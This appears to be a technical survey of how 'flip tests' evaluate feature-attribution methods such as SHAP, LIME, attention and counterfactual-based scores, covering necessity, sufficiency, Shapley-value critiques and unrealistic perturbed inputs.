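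Albini and colleagues trained XGBoost models, which are ensembles of decision trees, on home-equity credit applications (HELOC), Lending Club loans and wine ratings. They explained up to 4,000 unfavourable predictions per dataset. The strongest alternative to Counterfactual SHAP was SHAP with a background drawn from all training examples that received the opposite prediction. The table gives the percentage of inputs on which Counterfactual SHAP led to a flip with less change to the features, minus the percentage on which it led to a flip with more change.

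| Dataset | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Lending Club | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Wine quality | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |

These wins are modest. Without ties, a net lead of 6.3 points means winning on about 53% of inputs and losing on 47%. Counterfactual SHAP beats the baselines on all three datasets, according to the paper, but it loses on two of them when only one feature can change. A net win rate also doesn't measure how much smaller the feature changes needed to flip the predictions were.

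The number of neighbours matters a lot. Counterfactual SHAP lost by 31.7 points on HELOC at $k=5$ with a single neighbour, and by 37.0 points on the wine data with 1,000 neighbours. The wine result is odd because that dataset has only 3,428 training examples, so 1,000 neighbours and "all examples with the opposite prediction" should be fairly similar backgrounds and give similar SHAP values.

The likely explanation is the direction in which each feature was changed. Ordinary SHAP does not supply directions, so Albini and colleagues based the competitors' directions on the correlation between each feature and the outcome across the whole training set. Counterfactual SHAP based its directions on its neighbours' averages. Because both the rankings and the sources of directions differed, some of the wins in the table may have little to do with the ranking. Giving both methods the same directions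 would isolate the ranking's effect.

### Attention rankings in text classifiers

In text classification, the debate was about attention weights. Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that multiplying each weight by its gradient gave a better ranking than the weight alone. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this in 2021 by deleting tokens from five sets of texts. They used two kinds of attention and five encoders, which are the parts of a network that represent each token. One encoder was BERT, a pretrained language model, and the other four were smaller networks.

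They also tested three rankings that do not use attention: word omission (how much the probability falls when a word is left out), the input multiplied by its gradient, and integrated gradients. Averaging their published results over datasets and attention types gives these fractions of tokens deleted before the flip, where lower is better:

| Ranking | BERT | Four smaller encoders |
|---|---|---|
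| Attention | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gradient of attention | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Word omission | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Input × gradient | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.28 |

Attention times its gradient beat plain attention with every encoder, but the best method depended on the encoder. Word omission needed the fewest deletions in nine of the ten BERT comparisons, while integrated gradients came first or tied for first in 35 of the 40 comparisons with smaller encoders. Input times gradient went from second best to worst.

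Chrysostomou and Aletras mainly proposed TaSc, a change to the classifier that gives each word in the vocabulary a learned weight regardless of context. With the simplest version of TaSc, the fraction of tokens deleted to flip a prediction using attention times gradient fell from 0.32 to 0.17 for one kind of attention and from 0.41 to 0.21 for the other. On long medical records, the average number of deleted tokens fell from 220 to 44. Attention times gradient with TaSc also beat all three other rankings in 40 of 50 comparisons.

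In those 50 comparisons, the attention ranking ran on classifiers with TaSc and its competitors ran on classifiers without it, so the results do not show that the attention ranking is better. The competitors also usually needed fewer deletions on the TaSc classifiers, so at least part of the improvement came from those classifiers' predictions being easier to flip. Comparing all the rankings on the same TaSc classifier would show how much of the improvement came from the attention ranking itself.

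Chrysostomou and Aletras found very low fractions, such as 0.02 on medical records, but these may be specific to their classifiers and texts. Flipping predictions seemed to take far more deletions with the much larger language models that Huang and Chan tested in 2026.

### Importance scores from counterfactuals

A more direct way to get a ranking that flips predictions is to start with counterfactuals. CounterShapley, from Meulemeester and colleagues, takes one counterfactual and uses Shapley values to divide the credit among its $K$ changed features. The original input is the baseline, and the values add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the counterfactual and the original.

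In the paper's example, a model refuses a credit card to a 20-year-old with a salary of $1,200 because the score of 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.5. At age 28 with a salary of $4,000, the score would be 0.95. Suppose the higher salary alone would raise the score to 0.40 and the higher age alone would raise it to 0.35. Salary then adds 0.20 if it changes first and 0.60 if it changes second, for an average of 0.40. Age adds 0.15 if it changes first and 0.55 if it changes second, for an average of 0.35. Of the total increase of 0.75, salary therefore accounts for 53.3% and age for 46.7%, which match the shares in the paper.

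The paper's faster "greedy" version makes the most effective change first and credits each change with what it adds at that point. In this example, it would credit salary with 0.20 and age with 0.55, so age would look far more important only because it was changed second.

CounterShapley needs up to $2^K$ runs of the model, where $K$ is the number of features the counterfactual changes. Most counterfactuals change only a few features, so the number of runs is manageable and the scores are sparse. On artificial data with three informative features and three random ones, CounterShapley gave the informative features nonzero scores in 31% to 84% of explanations and the random ones in 3% to 7%. SHAP and LIME gave all six features nonzero scores every time. Meulemeester and colleagues did not run a flip test and describe their comparisons as "not quality assessments".

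Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025), in *FLEX*, use many counterfactuals instead of one and count how often each feature changes. For an input $x$ with $N$ counterfactuals $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(N)}$, the importance of feature $j$ is

$$f_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[z^{(k)}_j \neq x_j\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the feature changed and 0 if it did not. For numerical features, the user can set a threshold so that tiny changes do not count. Averaging $f_j$ over similar inputs gives a regional score, and averaging over the whole dataset gives a global one. An earlier tool called DiCE, which generates several varied counterfactuals per input, already offered the individual and global counts. FLEX adds the regional scores and the threshold.

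Keshtmand and colleagues trained random forests on 4,269 loan applications and on 12,316 road accidents in Addis Ababa, then used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each of 200 inputs per dataset. For loans, FLEX and SHAP both had credit score, loan term and loan amount as the top three features. Credit score changed in 76% of counterfactuals and loan term in only 20%. SHAP ranked annual income fourth, while FLEX ranked it seventh. For accidents, FLEX ranked driving experience first and SHAP ranked junction type first. This study did not include a flip test either, so we don't know whether changing features in FLEX's order or SHAP's would flip predictions sooner.

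Ranking features by how often counterfactuals change them ignores which features change together, so flipping a prediction may take more changes than necessary. Suppose that four of ten counterfactuals change A and B, three change C and D, and three change C and E. C has the highest frequency (0.6), followed by A and B (0.4 each). Changing C and then A completes none of the pairs, so the prediction may flip only at the third feature, even though every counterfactual needed only two changes. A global ranking would probably do even worse for individual cases. In two groups of similar accidents, the correlations between regional and global scores were only 0.35 and 0.50.

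The scores also depend on the program that makes the counterfactuals. Keshtmand and colleagues barred changes to age and sex in the accident data, so neither could score above zero, however much a model relied on it. Albini and colleagues point out that frequency methods can also give a high score to a feature the model ignores, if that feature tends to change along with one the model uses.

### When a win is built in

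SEDC runs the flip test as part of its search, and CounterShapley and FLEX start from inputs that have already flipped. For methods like these, a low flip rank may show only that the search worked.

Suppose the flip test copies its new values from the same counterfactual that CounterShapley used. A proper counterfactual has no unnecessary changes, so the prediction flips only after all $K$ changes are made. If every change has a positive score, CounterShapley ranks those $K$ features first and gets a flip rank of $K$, the minimum under this rule. Any other order of the same $K$ features, including a random one, would also get $K$, so the Shapley calculation doesn't improve the result.

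Sorting features by signed score can even delay the flip. Meulemeester and colleagues show a wine whose counterfactual includes a change with a negative score. The score is negative because the change usually moves the model the wrong way, but this wine's prediction can't flip without it. Sorting by signed score would put this feature below all the unchanged ones, so the prediction would flip only at the last feature.

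A simple check for this is to keep the method's top features but shuffle their order, then see whether the flip rank gets worse. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) reports a similar check on a method for boosted decision trees. The method uses a formula to pick an accepted case to compare with a refused applicant, then recommends copying that case's values on the decisive features. Using the formula to pick the best case flipped at least 96.7% of decisions, while picking an arbitrary eligible case flipped at least 96.5%. Nearly all of the success therefore came from copying an accepted case rather than from the formula for choosing one.

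When a method flips predictions soonest, the result is more meaningful if the test's perturbation rule wasn't used to build the ranking. In the earlier three-feature example, a search that replaces features with their means would put b first and get a flip rank of 1, but the same ranking would get 2 if the test instead lowered each feature by one standard deviation. A ranking that stayed near the minimum flip rank under both rules would reflect something about the model beyond one set of replacement values.

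The gap between the median flip rank of a random order and the minimum possible also shows how much a method could improve on chance. On the 20 Newsgroups data, LIME and SHAP each had a median flip rank of 1, compared with 8 for the random explainer. Since no flip rank can be below 1, each method's ranking was perfect on at least half of the inputs, although neither used flips to choose its order.

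LIME and SHAP beat SEDC on Facebook, which is good evidence for them there because SEDC was designed for this test. Counterfactual SHAP has a partial advantage, since its background and directions both point towards the other class. But its wins were not guaranteed, because its closest competitor also uses examples from the other class and beat it in some settings.

None of this matters to someone who only wants a small set of changes that flips the decision. A direct search is a sensible way to find one, even though it was built to pass the test.

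### Whether any order of methods holds up

The most consistent result is that informed rankings beat random ones. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, SHAP beat all twenty random orders in each of 120 combinations of model and random seed. In the 2019 experiments, the exceptions were the Flickr, online shopping and fraud data, where the compared inputs had so few features that almost any order worked.

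Attention times its gradient also beat plain attention in both studies that compared them. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that it did so on average for every encoder, every dataset and both kinds of attention.

Beyond that, the order changes from study to study. LIME did slightly better than SHAP on behavioural data and slightly worse on freight. Chrysostomou and Aletras left out LIME because earlier work on text had found it weaker than word omission and gradient methods. Word omission and integrated gradients swapped ranks between BERT and the smaller encoders, even though a single study tested them with the same texts and deletion rule. A ranking from one kind of model is a poor guide to another, so anyone choosing a method by its flip rank should compare the candidates on the model they want to explain.

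## What an early flip shows about faithfulness, and what it misses

Choosing an attribution method by its flip rank makes sense if an early flip is a sign of faithfulness. The argument for this has four premises:

1. For a given prediction, the model relies on some features more than others, and a faithful attribution ranks those features first.
2. Changing a feature that the model relies on heavily moves the output more than changing one it hardly uses.
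3. These effects add up, so changing the features in order of reliance takes the output to the threshold in the fewest steps.
4. Unfaithful rankings usually take more steps.

There is probably no single correct order, since the made-up lender had three defensible ones. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) expect even small changes to the most important features to influence the prediction, and changes to the least important ones to have little influence unless they are large. So if a perturbation rule changes some features much more than others, the size of the effect may not reflect how much the model relies on each feature. The effects of changing several features add up in additive models, but not when features interact.

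An early flip is evidence that a ranking is faithful only if unfaithful rankings tend to flip the prediction later. Showing that faithful rankings flip it early is not enough. In the five-feature example, a fifth of random orders reach the best possible flip rank of 2. When the same input starts close to the threshold, every order gets a flip rank of 1, so an early flip is no evidence about the ranking.

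### What a flip proves

Even without these premises, a flip at rank $k$ proves that the model uses the $k$-th feature. Changing the top $k$ features together, to the values that the rule supplies, changes the predicted class of this input, and changing only the top $k-1$ does not.

An early flip does not prove that the model uses every changed feature, since the changed set can include features it ignores. The flip also does not show what other replacement values would do. It may even happen only because the changed input is unlike anything in the training data.

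### Necessary features and sufficient features

The flip test measures only whether a set of features is necessary for a prediction, meaning that changing those features alters the outcome. It does not measure whether the set is sufficient, meaning that keeping those features preserves the outcome, as in the earlier loan examples.

A hypothetical lender records three Boolean features: whether an applicant has a job (feature 1), has a clean credit record (feature 2) and applied online (feature 3). It ignores feature 3. One applicant has a 1 for all three, and the lender approves the loan. Perturbing a feature negates its value.

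A strict lender requires both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Negating either feature leads to a refusal, so the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 both have a flip rank of 1. But the second order ranks $x_3$, which the lender ignores, above $x_2$, which could flip the decision by itself. The test misses this error because the error comes after the flip.

A lenient lender requires only a job ($x_1$) OR a clean record ($x_2$). Either is sufficient for approval, so when an applicant has both, negating one alone doesn't change the prediction. Flipping it requires negating both. An attribution that gives all the credit to the job identifies a valid reason for the approval, but its flip rank is 2 or 3, depending on how the tester breaks the tie between the other two features.

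One can test sufficiency by starting with all three features negated and restoring them in ranked order until the lender approves again. The table gives both counts. Features 1 and 2 play the same role, so swapping them in the ranking changes neither count.

| Order | Strict lender: changes to flip | Strict lender: features to restore approval | Lenient lender: changes to flip | Lenient lender: features to restore approval |
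|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

For the strict lender, only the restoring test shows that 1, 3, 2 is worse than 1, 2, 3, while for the lenient lender, only the flip test does. Running both tests therefore exposes the error in either case.

The attribution scores may be the same for both lenders. SHAP with an all-zero baseline gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for each. Someone who sees only these scores can't tell whether the applicant would still get the loan without the job.

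### LIME and SHAP under both tests

Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, measured the necessity and sufficiency of the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest. They used two programs that generate counterfactuals: DiCE and their own version of Wachter and colleagues' method. For necessity, they let the program change only one feature and recorded the share of requested counterfactuals that it found. For sufficiency, they fixed that feature, let all the others change, and recorded how much the success rate fell. For $N$ inputs with $n$ counterfactuals requested for each:

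$$\text{Necessity}_j = \frac{\text{found when only } j \text{ can change}}{nN}$$

$$\text{Sufficiency}_j = \frac{\text{found when all can change} - \text{found when } j \text{ is fixed}}{nN}$$

For example, if the program finds 780 of 800 counterfactuals with every feature free and 700 with income fixed, income has a sufficiency of 10%.

They tested 200 inputs from each of three datasets and requested between one and eight counterfactuals per input. The table summarises the results for the top three features, tested one at a time. The sufficiency results come from DiCE.

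| Dataset | Features | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-Credit | 20 | Never above 50%, often below 30% | Near 0 |
| Adult-Income | 8 | Mostly low, but less so than on German-Credit | Near 0 |
| LendingClub | 8 | Almost 100% for LIME's top feature with one counterfactual, then falling | Below 20% |

LendingClub has an unusually dominant feature, a loan grade that the company bases on credit score and other factors. LIME ranked it first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. On German-Credit, by contrast, changing only the features outside the top three produced almost every counterfactual requested. Letting the top three change together raised the success rate, but not to 100% when the program had to find more than one counterfactual per input.

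When $n = 1$, the necessity of the top feature is the share of predictions that flip at rank 1, under a rule that searches for the best new value. By this measure, at most half of the German-Credit predictions had a flip rank of 1 with either method. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, which supports using these rankings to find flips. One exception was on a hospital dataset with more than 200 features, where changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced more counterfactuals than changing its first.

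The low necessity scores are hard to interpret. A Boolean feature has only one other value, so changing it alone gives at most one counterfactual. If eight counterfactuals are requested, the feature's necessity cannot exceed 12.5%, however much the model relies on it. Comparing one top feature with the 17 features outside the top three is also uneven.

Sufficiency is also a hard standard to meet. Mothilal and colleagues describe a model that predicts 1 when $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \geq 0.5$. Feature 1 has four times the weight of either other feature, but it is not sufficient, because the score is only 0.4 if the others are 0. On German-Credit, there may have been no single necessary or sufficient feature for LIME and SHAP to find. Testing every feature and comparing the best one with the top-ranked one would show whether the ranking was bad or the decision had no dominant feature.

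### Sizes, signs and the distance to the threshold

The flip test uses only the order of the scores, so attributions that divide the importance very differently can get the same flip rank, as with the six indices for the refused 22-year-old.

If the tester sorts features by the absolute value of their scores, reversing the sign of every score also leaves the flip rank unchanged. An attribution that wrongly counts a high income against the applicant could therefore get a perfect flip rank. Sorting by signed score would expose this error, because it would move the features that supported the decision to the bottom.

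The test also doesn't detect influence too weak to flip the prediction. In the medical allocation study, for example, the largest shift in probability rarely flipped the model's choice. Ge and colleagues therefore measure both validity, the share of predictions that flip, and soft validity, the average fall in the probability of the original class.

Whether a prediction flips can depend more on the input left after the change than on the feature that was changed. Ge and colleagues describe two sentences that differ only in the last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other. The model classifies the first as positive and the second as negative, and an explanation identifies the last word as important in each. Deleting that word leaves the same text in both cases, and the model must classify it as either positive or negative. Only one of the two predictions flips, so the explanation passes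 the test for one sentence and fails it for the other, even though the last word is the only difference between them.

One alternative is to search for new values of the chosen features and divide validity by the average distance between the original and changed inputs, so that flips requiring smaller changes count for more. These scores were among the best at matching known correct explanations, but the explanations came from logistic regression. Its feature effects add up, which makes it an easy case for any test based on flips.

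Distance from the threshold is a particular problem when comparing models. A tester might conclude that SHAP explains one model more faithfully than another, when the first model's scores were only closer to the threshold. Comparing each flip rank with the minimum and the chance value helps prevent this mistake.

### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

A bad flip rank can be just as hard to interpret. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) construct classifiers for which Shapley values rank features that cannot affect the prediction above the one that can. One of these classifiers has three Boolean features and returns class 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. Otherwise it returns the number of the highest-numbered feature equal to 1, or 0 if there is none. The input (1, 0, 0) gets class 1, and that prediction changes only if feature 1 changes.

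They compute exact Shapley values, treating the class labels as numbers and all combinations of features as equally likely. The average output is then 1.5. Learning that feature 3 is off lowers it to 1, because this rules out class 3. The Shapley values are −0.04 for feature 1, −0.17 for feature 2 and −0.29 for feature 3. Sorting them by absolute value gives the order 3, 2, 1 and a flip rank of 3, the worst possible.

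This result depends on averaging class labels as if they were numbers, although they are only names. If the Shapley values instead explained whether the class is 1, feature 1 would get 0.5 and the others 0, giving a perfect flip rank of 1. In a later paper, *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé acknowledge the criticism that treating classes as ordered numbers is somewhat artificial.

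A Boolean classifier in Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, avoids this objection. It returns 1 when feature 4 is on and exactly two of features 1, 2 and 3 are on. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) gets class 0, because all three are on. Negating any one of them flips the prediction. Negating feature 4 does not, and no smallest set of changes that flips the prediction includes it. Yet feature 4 gets the largest score, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. Its score comes from these averages:

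| How many of features 1–3 are known | Average output, feature 4 unknown | Average output, feature 4 known | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, feature 4 is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the others, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 11/64, or about 0.17.

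The same scores can get the best or the worst possible result depending on how the tester sorts them. Sorting by absolute value puts feature 4 first, and negating it makes class 1 impossible, so the prediction never flips. If the tester instead sorts by how much each feature supported class 0, features 1, 2 and 3 come first and the flip rank is 1.

Such rankings also occur outside constructed examples. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one smallest sufficient set. For a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, they found that an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases (20%). For a tree for classifying fruit as ripe or unripe, this happened in 82 of 486 cases (17%).

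A flip test can miss these errors. For one meningitis case, the Shapley values were 0.357 for age, −0.143 for petechiae (small red spots on the skin), and 0.045 each for vomiting and place of residence. The smallest sufficient sets were age with vomiting, and age with residence. Age is in both sets, so changing it alone flips the prediction, and the flip rank is 1, the best possible score. Petechiae is in neither set and is irrelevant, yet it ranks second by absolute value. The test misses this error because it stops after the first feature.

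### Whether Shapley values answer a different question

One reply is that Shapley values measure how much the model's average output changes when a feature's value becomes known, not which features can flip a prediction. In the Boolean example, class 1 requires feature 4 to be on, so learning that it is on makes class 1 more likely until the other features rule that class out. Feature 4's positive score correctly shows that the feature counted against class 0.

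The petechiae score makes sense for the same reason. In that decision tree, having the spots is enough for the same diagnosis, so learning that a patient has none makes the diagnosis less likely on average.

Huang and Marques-Silva consider this reply and reject it. They construct cases in which the only decisive feature scores 0 while irrelevant features get nonzero scores, and say they would be mystified if any reading of such scores did not mislead people. They also quote an earlier justification for Shapley values, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This is true if "influence" includes the feature's effect on all the inputs in the average, but false if it means only the effect of changing the feature in this particular input. Many people reading an explanation of their own loan decision would probably assume the second meaning.

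Shapley values can still be used to explain flips if the user chooses the background for that purpose, as Albini and colleagues did with Counterfactual SHAP. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that such scores are equivalent to counting how often each feature changes in the counterfactuals, provided the counterfactuals meet certain conditions.

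Marques-Silva and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the average output with a yes-or-no value:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ are sufficient for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the Boolean example, features 1, 2 and 3 then get 1/3 each and feature 4 gets 0. Irrelevant features always get 0, because adding one never makes an insufficient set sufficient. But the scores are still 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for both the strict and the lenient lender, so you can't tell from this version how many changes a flip would take either.

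Checking sufficiency exactly is too slow for large models, so the check uses a sample of inputs. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the original on those features gets the same prediction. A set can pass by luck if the sample contains no exceptions.

### What an attribution reveals about a small change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* asks whether someone who sees only an attribution can work out how the model responds when one feature changes slightly. The main theorem covers complete and linear attributions, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. It makes two further assumptions:

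- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range in question.
- The type of model is flexible enough to follow any chosen pattern within that range and a different one outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, no test that uses only the attribution can reliably distinguish any two patterns within the range, such as the output rising or falling with the feature. If a test correctly identifies every rising model with probability at least $p$, it correctly identifies some falling models with probability at most $1-p$, so in the worst case it does no better than a coin toss.

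An example with one feature shows why. Suppose an applicant earns $30,000, the baseline is $50,000, and the model's scores at these incomes are 0.4 and 0.7. By completeness, the attribution is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. One model's score might rise steadily between the two incomes, while another's might fall around $30,000 and climb later. Both models give an attribution of −0.3, but a $1,000 raise would increase the applicant's score under the first and lower it under the second.

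Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a feature in an additive model must get the same attribution as it would in a model of its own. Changing the model away from the input can give a feature any attribution, whatever the model's behaviour near the input. So an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that a feature has no effect, and a positive one doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature raises the output.

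This is a worst-case result, and real models might be better behaved, so the researchers also studied a random family of simple curves, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ follows a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, for a certain range of baselines, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of the curves.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and moved individual features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment, both at finding the helpful direction and at finding the features the model was sensitive to. LIME and the plain gradient did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

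The flip test runs the model on changed inputs, so its results are still informative despite the theorem. But the theorem limits what we can infer from a good flip rank about other changes. If replacing an income of $30,000 with $50,000 flips a decision at rank 1, the applicant still doesn't know whether a $1,000 raise would help.

The theorem also has exceptions. Complete and linear attributions recover the behaviour of linear models. The plain gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change, though this doesn't apply to Boolean features, which can't change by small amounts. In the one-feature example, the attribution of −0.3 gives the exact effect of moving all the way to the baseline.

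### Tying the test to a task

The best defence of the flip test is to use it for a stated task, so that it no longer has to stand in for faithfulness in general. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the task precisely and then running the model on the inputs that matter. To find out whether a model responds to one feature, for instance, one can try $n$ random values of it. This never reports an effect that isn't there, and it detects a real one with a probability of at least

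$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output worth detecting, $\delta$ is how far the feature can move, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

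The flip test can be a direct measurement of this kind. In Ramon and colleagues' film example, suppose a person wants the model to stop predicting their gender correctly and is willing to remove films from their list in the order of a ranking. The flip rank is then the number of films they have to remove. This holds whether or not the ranking is faithful. The person also has no use for the order of the films ranked below the flip or the sizes of the scores.

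The same flip rank could be useless to an auditor who wants to know whether an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark unrelated to the disease. If changing part of the lung flips the diagnosis at rank 1, the test stops before it reaches the watermark, and the model may still be using it. A better test is to change only the watermark on many X-rays and record how much the predicted probability changes, whether or not the diagnosis flips.

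## Unrealistic inputs and agreement with other measures

An X-ray still looks realistic after its watermark is edited, but changing several features of a loan application can produce an applicant who could not exist. Such an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from, and the model's decision about it may have little to do with how the model treats real applicants.

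### Ordinary values in impossible combinations

Every new value can be ordinary while the combination is impossible. Suppose a lender records income before tax, $g$, and after tax, $n$, in thousands of dollars. Tax takes 30% from everyone, so $n = 0.7g$ in every training record. Here are two models that training might produce, each of which approves scores above zero:

$$f_A = g - 40 \qquad\qquad f_B = g - 40 + 4\,(n - 0.7g)$$

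The bracketed term is zero for every real applicant, so the two models always agree on real applications. For example, an applicant with a before-tax income of 60 and an after-tax income of 42 scores 20 under both. If the perturbation rule replaces features with their averages, 50 and 35, starting with after-tax income, Model A's score stays at 20 but Model B's falls to −8, so Model B's prediction flips at rank 1. Replacing before-tax income as well gives the average applicant, whom both models approve with a score of 10.

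Model B approves the original applicant, the average applicant and every real applicant in between. Its prediction flips for an applicant who pays $25,000 in tax on an income of $60,000, a combination that doesn't occur in the data.

With more features, most of the test can take place on inputs like this. Take eight normally distributed, standardised features with a correlation of 0.85 between each pair, and a person who is two standard deviations above average on all of them. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination of values is, allowing for the correlations. In this population it averages 8 and exceeds 26.1 for only one person in a thousand. Replacing the features with their means one by one gives these distances:

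| Features replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 4.6 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 54.5 | 40.3 | 0 |

The person starts out fairly typical and ends up exactly average, but every step shown in between is rarer than one in a thousand.

How much this matters probably depends on the type of model. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, trained four types on artificial data with these same correlations. They set one feature at a time to a series of values, left the others alone, and averaged the model's output at each value to get a curve for every feature. The sum of these curves reproduced 89% and 91% of the variance in the predictions of the two tree ensembles, but only 54% for a neural network and 62% for a support vector machine. They attribute this difference to trees only being able to output values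 learned from the training data, while the smoother models extrapolate, but they did not test this directly. They also did not count flips. A tree ensemble's prediction can still flip on an unrealistic input, because an output in the normal range can be on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Whether such a flip counts

One could argue that the flip is a fact about the model, since model B does refuse the applicant with the huge tax bill. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) agree with that much in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Earlier critics worried that one couldn't tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because the change in features caused the change in prediction.

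Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on other things, such as a neural network's random starting weights. In the loan example, the data don't determine whether the model learned is A or B, so whether the flip happens may be a matter of luck.

Hase and colleagues also deleted random tokens from texts in five ways and recorded how far accuracy fell. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy fell by up to 10.45 percentage points more when they replaced the tokens' numerical representations with zeros than when they replaced the tokens with a special mask symbol. They deleted the same tokens each time, so the difference came from the replacement.

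Hase and colleagues recommend training the model on damaged inputs from the start. Each training batch contains every text twice, once whole and once with only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy on whole texts by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets, and raised it on damaged ones by up to 22.9 points. It also made comprehensiveness scores much worse. For explanations found by random search on a set of yes-or-no questions, the average fall in probability shrank from 55.8 points to 31.6. They think that strange inputs make it easier to find deletions that push the model to an extreme. They measured accuracy and probability, not flips, but flip ranks on ordinary models may look too good for the same reason.

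This remedy works for someone who can still choose how to train the model, but an auditor who applied it to a finished model would be explaining a different model.

### How often changed texts leave the data

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, counted flips and measured how often the changed texts were out-of-distribution. They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google: one with extra training on the classification task, and the general version that follows instructions. They counted a changed text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts.

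The table gives the percentage of changed texts that crossed this line. Each range covers six attribution methods, with each method's results averaged over changing 10% to 50% of the tokens. The "editors" in the last row are three other language models, which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained to fill gaps with fluent text.

| Replacement | General model, film reviews | General model, news | Task-trained model, film reviews |
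|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the token | 20–84 | 12–75 | 0–2 |
| "Unknown" symbol | 97–100 | 98–100 | 1–3 |
| Mask symbol | 93–100 | 86–98 | 0–1 |
| Block attention to the token | 63–81 | 51–79 | 0 |
| Text from an editor | 1–11 | 5–8 | 0–2 |

For the general model, nearly every text with a mask or "unknown" symbol was out-of-distribution. When tokens were erased instead, the rate depended on the attribution method used to choose them. Erasing the tokens with the largest gradients produced an out-of-distribution text about 20% of the time, while erasing the tokens ranked highest by gradient times input did so 84% of the time. A flip test that erases tokens would therefore evaluate gradient times input on out-of-distribution texts much more often than it would the plain gradient method.

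The low figures for the task-trained model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think such models are less sensitive to damaged text. But the detector relies on how likely the model rates each text, so the extra training may simply have made the detector worse at identifying damaged text.

### Replacements from a learned model

Their flip test uses the editors. It masks the top 10% of tokens and asks an editor to fill the gaps with text that fits another class. If the prediction doesn't flip, it masks 20%, and so on up to 50%. These are the percentages of predictions that flipped, averaged over the three editors, with 200 texts per dataset:

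| Ranking | Task-trained: review sentences | Full reviews | News | General: review sentences | Full reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 68 | 75 | 19 | 33 | 39 | 13 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 54 | 59 | 24 | 30 | 34 | 18 |
| Gradient × input | 32 | 51 | 22 | 27 | 46 | 18 |
| SHAP | 21 | 32 | 17 | 25 | 43 | 18 |
| Random | 22 | 36 | 18 | 21 | 39 | 19 |

Gradient size was clearly the best ranking for the task-trained model on film reviews. On news, no ranking did much better than random for either model, and gradient size did worse than random for the general model.

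Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also report the average share of tokens masked, counting texts that never flipped as 50%. With one editor on review sentences, this was 33.5% for gradient size and 44.6% for the random ranking. Almost all of the difference comes from the texts that never flipped, rather than from earlier flips. Among the texts that did flip, both averages work out at about 26%. This second comparison is not quite fair to gradient size, because its average includes many texts that the random ranking could not flip.

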